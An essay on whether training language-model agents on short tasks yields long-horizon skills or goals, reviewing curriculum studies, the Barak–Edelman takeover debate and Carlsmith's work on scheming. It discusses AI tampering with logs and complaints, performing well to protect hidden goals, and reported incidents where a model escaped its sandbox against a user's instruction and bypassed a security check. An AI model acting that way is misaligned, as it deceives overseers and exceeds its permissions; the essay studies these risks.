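A language-model agent is a language model that can act, for example by running code or editing files, and then read the results. Most such agents, like the language models that played Diplomacy, have no built-in search and no value function trained on their task.

Researchers have tested by experiment whether these agents can carry out long strategies. Whether the agents will have aims that outlast their tasks is a separate question, and the debate about it still rests mostly on argument.

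### What the games supplied

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, which was possible because the game runs on a computer and every match starts afresh. An agent that runs a company's product launch can't repeat the launch a million times. A match also has a clear end and an undisputed winner, while people may argue for years about whether a research project succeeded. Dota 2 also gives frequent signs of progress, such as gold and destroyed towers, which OpenAI turned into rewards.

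Long tasks become very hard to learn without signs of progress. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and earns reward only if every step is right. It succeeds in about 11% of its attempts at a ten-step task, but in only about one in 70,000 attempts at a 50-step task. Almost all its attempts at the longer task earn nothing, so it has little to learn from.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem. When only the final outcome earns reward, the training signal shrinks exponentially relative to the noise as the task gets longer. The paper proposes rewarding the model at each turn for reaching points on a reference solution. On chains of number puzzles and matrix calculations, this sped up training, and the advantage grew exponentially with task length. But these tasks have a known structure,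 so the researchers could work out the correct intermediate points in advance.

Researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, created such signs of progress for more realistic work. *Tev* (2026) presents 1,170 task environments in seven domains, each with a measure of partial progress that a computer can check. Rewarding a model at every step based on this measure let it learn tasks that it otherwise could not. On the computing and mathematics parts of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the trained model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when each had five attempts. It also improved on command-line tasks from another benchmark, although its training data related only to Agents' Last Exam.

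These rewards serve the same purpose as OpenAI's reward for towers. Someone still has to decide what counts as progress, which is easier for a programming task than for a five-year research programme. In comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that longer horizons require more "tricks" to make learning work from start to finish.

### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

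An agent that could apply what it learned on short tasks to long ones would need fewer of these tricks. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in agents that learn to reach whatever place they are given as a goal. Their theory relies on a measure of distance, d, that obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here s is the start, g the goal and w any waypoint. An agent that always reduces such a distance as fast as possible can choose the same move whether it is heading for the goal or for a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose it already handles every goal within 10 metres perfectly. The best route to a goal 20 metres away has a waypoint at 10 metres, so the agent sets off correctly, and it can finish the trip because only 10 metres remain. Repeating the argument extends its range to 40 metres, then 80, and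 eventually to every goal it can reach.

The proof requires the agent to succeed at every short trip from every starting point, including every place a long trip passes through. Real agents also succeed less often each time the distance doubles. If an agent keeps a fraction η of its success rate at each doubling, its success rate after n doublings is ηⁿ times the original rate.

The best method had an η of about 0.8 on a simple navigation task, which would leave about half the original success rate at eight times the distance. Several others had an η of about 0.5, which would leave about an eighth. The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away. Some methods still reached more distant goals, but none did so perfectly.

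The best method used a network whose structure guarantees the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues expect bootstrapping to produce the same ability in small tasks, since it also joins short stretches of experience into longer ones. They left language agents for future work.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models. They chained school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number needed in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy it determines the length of a letter. They trained a small, three-billion-parameter model and rewarded it only for the correct final answer.

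The table shows the percentage of chains the model solved. The three training methods used equal amounts of computing power.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained only on chains of five | Trained on chains of one to five, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
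| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems barely helped with longer chains. The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if its errors had been independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that the model doesn't learn from single problems, such as keeping track of earlier results.

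Training only on chains of five problems failed for a different reason. The model solved so few of them that it rarely earned any reward. Gradually lengthening the chains fixed this, because practice at each length made the next one learnable. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7% before training.

The model's skills carried over to some other tasks. Its score rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition for talented school students and from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic problems, but fell slightly on geometry. It also solved a few chains longer than any in its training, though only 2.2% of chains of eight.

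Gradually lengthening the horizon during training worked for game-playing agents. OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reward horizon as the agent improved, and Straka and colleagues moved the bases further apart in Generals.io. *KLong* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work on very long research and coding tasks. Its model first learned from recordings of long tasks, which were cut into pieces, and then trained by reinforcement learning with time limits that increased in stages.

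However, the mathematics chains test endurance more than strategy. The prompt lists the problems in order, so the model never has to give up an early gain for a later one. The training method, unlike OpenAI Five's, uses no discount or value function. It compares the final reward with the average for similar attempts and credits the whole attempt with the difference. Because the reward is undiscounted, as in AlphaStar, the horizon is the length of the task.

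A model can fail on longer tasks for reasons other than an inability to plan further ahead. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy correct actions, without using reward. Each model had to process a series of tables in 4, 8 or 16 steps, choosing between two tool calls at each step. A small model trained on 4-step tasks completed all 20 test tasks with 4 steps, 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none with 16.

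The researchers then hid the contents of every table that the next step did not need. With no further training, the same model completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step tasks. It could carry out the later steps, but the accumulated tables seem to have interfered. Hiding them also gave the model a hint, because the researchers chose which tables to show by looking at the correct next action. A similar hint in words, with every table left visible, helped less.

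Even training at the full length did not guarantee success. Three small models that learned 16-step tasks with the tables hidden completed all 50 test tasks with the tables still hidden, but none when every table was visible. A much larger model completed 16 of 20 such tasks with every table visible and no training on them, so results from small models may overstate how badly current systems would do.

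OpenAI encountered a related problem in a far stronger system. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that specific training helped the new model follow them for longer. Even a model capable of original mathematics therefore needed skills for long tasks that it had not fully learned from shorter ones.

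### What human text adds

OpenAI Five began by acting at random and had to discover its strategies through play. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, including business plans, military histories and accounts of projects that succeeded or failed after years of work.

In a 2022 online debate, someone asked how an AI could learn long-term planning if it trained only on short time scales. The commenter who had started the thread, *Mechanism 1*, answered that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet understand reasonably well how the world changes over long periods. The commenter expected that understanding to keep improving even if developers did not lengthen the training horizon.

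AlphaStar is the game agent most comparable to a language model, because it copied people's preparations for later attacks without being rewarded for them. A language model can similarly pick up the habit of testing a design before building it, even if the benefit usually comes months later and its training tasks last an hour.

A short reward horizon may limit a language model less than an agent that starts from nothing, because the model has already learned from human text what a good plan looks like. But this knowledge does not ensure that the model can carry out such a plan. Before Motwani and colleagues trained their language model further, it solved fewer than 4% of chains of five school problems.

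Pretraining makes long-range behaviour harder to explain. If an agent trained on day-long tasks prepares for something a month away, it may have extended what it learned from reward, or it may be following a pattern from human writing. Researchers could compare the model before and after reinforcement learning to find out how much each contributed.

### Short-term goals and long-term strategies

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and a fellow computer scientist, Ben Edelman, argue that an AI takeover depends on assumptions that the evidence does not support. They distinguish kinds of work by when other people can judge the results. A software developer or an architect delivers a product that others can assess on its own merits, but nobody can assess a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

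Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to have their greatest advantage in short-term work, where developers can grade the results and gather plenty of training data. They think superior intelligence helps less with long-term strategy because small uncertainties grow until even a brilliant planner can predict no better than someone using simple rules. An AI with long-term goals would also have to compete with people who could use short-term AI systems as engineers and advisers.

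Barak and Edelman contrast two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase the company's market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only after considering a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such a strategy would work well in the real world, or that a company's board would trust it.

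Part of their evidence came from Swedish army tests, in which heads of large companies had lower average cognitive scores than doctors. This might mean that intelligence matters less for setting long-term strategy. Critics replied that experience and other abilities also affect how well someone runs a company. On the forum LessWrong, Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay and called the lack of good evidence a major source of uncertainty.

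The essay's account of AI training is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length, and OpenAI's internal model can work for days or weeks.

The claim most relevant to short training horizons is that short-term AI systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". This is true if "short-term" describes a system's goals, but much less certain if it means that developers trained the system on short-term results.

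In an exchange with Barak, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that selecting for success at a short-term goal might accidentally produce an agent with long-term goals. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who want many things unrelated to having children.

To help study this question, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures, in any combination, can't explain it. Much of OpenAI Five's play wouldn't qualify, because gold, kills and towers explain a good deal of it.

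### Lengthening the horizon to stop tampering

The most detailed objections came from a commenter who appears to be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, since Edelman's reply attributes one of Christiano's earlier posts to the commenter. The commenter agreed that AI systems would probably be relatively better at short-term work, but described two ways that training them for such work could still produce long-term goals.

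The thread *Mechanism 1* discusses the first. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and bases its reward on how the software performs in the first hour. The AI might learn to write good code, but it might also learn to alter the logs or delete complaints. Judging the code by reading it would avoid this incentive. The commenter expected companies to measure results anyway, because running an engineer's code is such a useful way to evaluate it.

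Months later, the company discovers the tampering from falling sales or conversations with users. It labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI could learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that the company would not catch later. In the second case, the company has taught it to care about what people will discover months later, although the original task lasted an hour.

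Repeating this correction would leave only the tampering that people never notice. The same selection could happen even if nobody trained on tampering discovered later. If 5% of AI systems had long-term goals and the rest kept getting caught in short-term tampering, a company that discarded the systems it caught would be left with the 5%.

Edelman objected that this would require businesses to ignore an obvious danger. An AI would have to hide its tampering almost perfectly, or people would notice some of the damage and become alarmed. Even if everyone recognised the danger and competition drove companies to use the method anyway, the companies would have to believe the tampering would not hurt their profits.

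The commenter replied that companies could quickly train away any tampering common enough to hurt profits, and that this quick fix was the danger. The commenter added that people might reasonably disagree about how serious the remaining risk was, and that some companies would accept it for fear of falling behind competitors. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering with short-term measurements would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time. That guess does not cover the later step from tampering to long-term goals.

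Another reply defended the essay by suggesting that separate AI systems divide the work. One would write the code, another would test it, and each would aim for a simple result that people could understand, such as a faster website. The commenter liked the idea but was unsure how far it would work. People overseeing such systems might be like non-experts trying to manage senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

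### Long-term goals that survive short-term training

In the commenter's second mechanism, an AI acquires a long-term goal by chance during training and works out that training will change this goal if it performs badly. So it performs well, even on tasks it does not care about, to keep the goal. Many different long-term goals would motivate this behaviour, while few short-term goals would produce equally good results. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes would not solve it.

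Edelman found the idea speculative but plausible, and gave reasons to doubt it. An AI whose goal is the task itself can improve through practice over many training runs, whereas one with a distant goal has to work out within each run why doing the task serves that goal, which is probably a less efficient way to score well. Edelman also argued that the mechanism would have to work very consistently to undermine the essay's conclusion. The commenter agreed that occasional failures would be much less dangerous, but pointed out that developers might not be able to tell which systems had failed.

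*Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates the two mechanisms by distinguishing two meanings of "episode." People often use the word for any convenient unit of training, such as a match or a conversation. Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actually pushes a model to achieve results. If a model works for one day but its reward depends on what users report a month later, the incentivized episode lasts at least a month.

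Correcting tampering months after it happens lengthens the incentivized episode. By contrast, an AI that performs well to protect a distant goal has a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode, however long that episode is.

Carlsmith describes two ways such goals could arise. A model might acquire one before it understands anything about its training. For example, rewarding a model for producing working software by the end of the day doesn't necessarily teach it to limit its goal to that day, so it may learn to pursue working software with no time limit. Alternatively, training might create or strengthen a long-term goal because that goal gives the model a reason to score well, as in the commenter's second mechanism.

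Language-model agents may not learn to pursue goals beyond the episode, partly because training will penalise a model that gives up reward during the episode to gain something afterwards. Developers can test whether a model would make this trade by offering it less reward now in return for a benefit after the episode ends. Such tests work best before the model understands its training well enough to recognise them and hide its preferences.

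Scoring well may also fail to protect a model's goals, because training can keep changing them. A model that understood this would have less reason to pretend. Because training changes a model in small steps, a long-range goal might at first extend only slightly past the end of an episode. Such a goal might reduce the model's reward without giving it enough reason to deceive anyone, in which case training would tend to remove the goal before it extended further.

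Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce scheming, assuming the models were goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. This estimate is for scheming as a whole, which requires more than a goal that extends beyond the episode.

Developers might also get long-term results without giving an AI long-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year, and asks for help from an AI that cares only about approval for its next suggestion. This AI may be enough if the person can recognise a good step without being able to think of it. It would then be helping with a year-long plan while aiming only for its next reward. MONA similarly relies on the overseer for foresight.

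### Testing Shah's argument

Shah expects reinforcement learning on tasks that last at most a week to produce systems that seek reward within those tasks. This argument has a gap, given Carlsmith's distinction. When a task's final result earns reward, the incentivized episode is at least as long as the task, but it can be longer. If developers discover the consequences of a week-long task six months later and revise its rewards in response, the task can teach a model to care about the next six months.

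Even then, training would directly reward planning over months rather than a permanent takeover, so Shah's conclusion could still hold. A goal with no time limit is a bigger problem for the argument. A model could acquire one from hour-long tasks as well as from month-long ones, so keeping tasks short does not prevent it. The penalty for sacrificing reward during training does protect against such a goal, but only if training includes situations where pursuing the goal would mean giving up reward now.

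Carlsmith and the commenter both give the outcome about a 25% chance. Their estimates are compatible with Shah's default prediction, since both imply that the outcome is more likely not to happen. People still have to decide how much effort a 25% chance justifies.

The incidents that OpenAI reported in July 2026 fit Shah's prediction fairly well. When earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain their actions), they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one test, a user told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then published them there.

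In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it. In both cases, the model seems to have been trying to complete its assigned task, and neither case shows a goal that continued after the task.

The incidents also show that a short-term goal guarantees little safety, because a model can break out of a sandbox without caring about long-term outcomes. OpenAI noted that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so checking single actions was no longer enough.

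OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it to alert the user. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the following weeks.

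OpenAI did not report how long the model's training tasks were, so we can't tell from the incidents whether the model persisted for longer than its training had rewarded.

### Where the game results apply

The game results are most relevant to what language-model agents are able to do. Rerun succeeded with a six-minute horizon in a 45-minute game, so an agent trained with a one-week reward horizon may still be able to carry out a month-long strategy. But Rerun received rewards for towers and gold throughout the match. A language-model agent is more likely to repeat this success in areas such as programming, where developers have built similar measures of progress, than in areas that lack them.

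The games also weaken the case for a sharp division between short-term systems and long-term strategy. Cicero searched only one turn ahead, but its value function estimated outcomes over the rest of the game. A company could similarly train an adviser to predict how each decision will affect profits in ten years. When a commenter proposed such a system, Edelman said it still seemed closer to a long-term agent.

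Games provide only weak evidence on whether chaos limits long-range planning. Lengthening OpenAI Five's horizon brought shrinking gains, as Barak and Edelman would expect if distant events were too unpredictable to plan for, but a poor value function could also explain this. Dota 2 also has fixed rules and two teams, so it may be far more predictable than an economy.

The MONA experiments showed that rewarding an agent for later consequences can teach it to cheat, which is relevant to part of the tampering argument. They did not test whether an agent would stop cheating or learn to hide it for longer if developers discovered the cheating long afterwards and trained against it.

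None of the game results shows whether an agent would have goals beyond its training episode. Researchers never gave OpenAI Five, AlphaStar or Cicero a choice between doing well in one match and gaining an advantage in the next. Without that choice, a Dota 2 agent that valued towers only in the current match would have played the same way as one that valued them in every future match.

Researchers could test whether a trained agent has a goal beyond the episode by letting it carry gold from one match into the next. If the agent had never encountered this rule in training and still gave up reward in the first match to save gold for the second, that would be some evidence of such a goal. The test would provide little evidence about whether an AI might perform well to protect its goals, because an AI would have to know it was in training to do that. OpenAI Five observed heroes, towers and gold,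 but nothing about the process that was changing its network.
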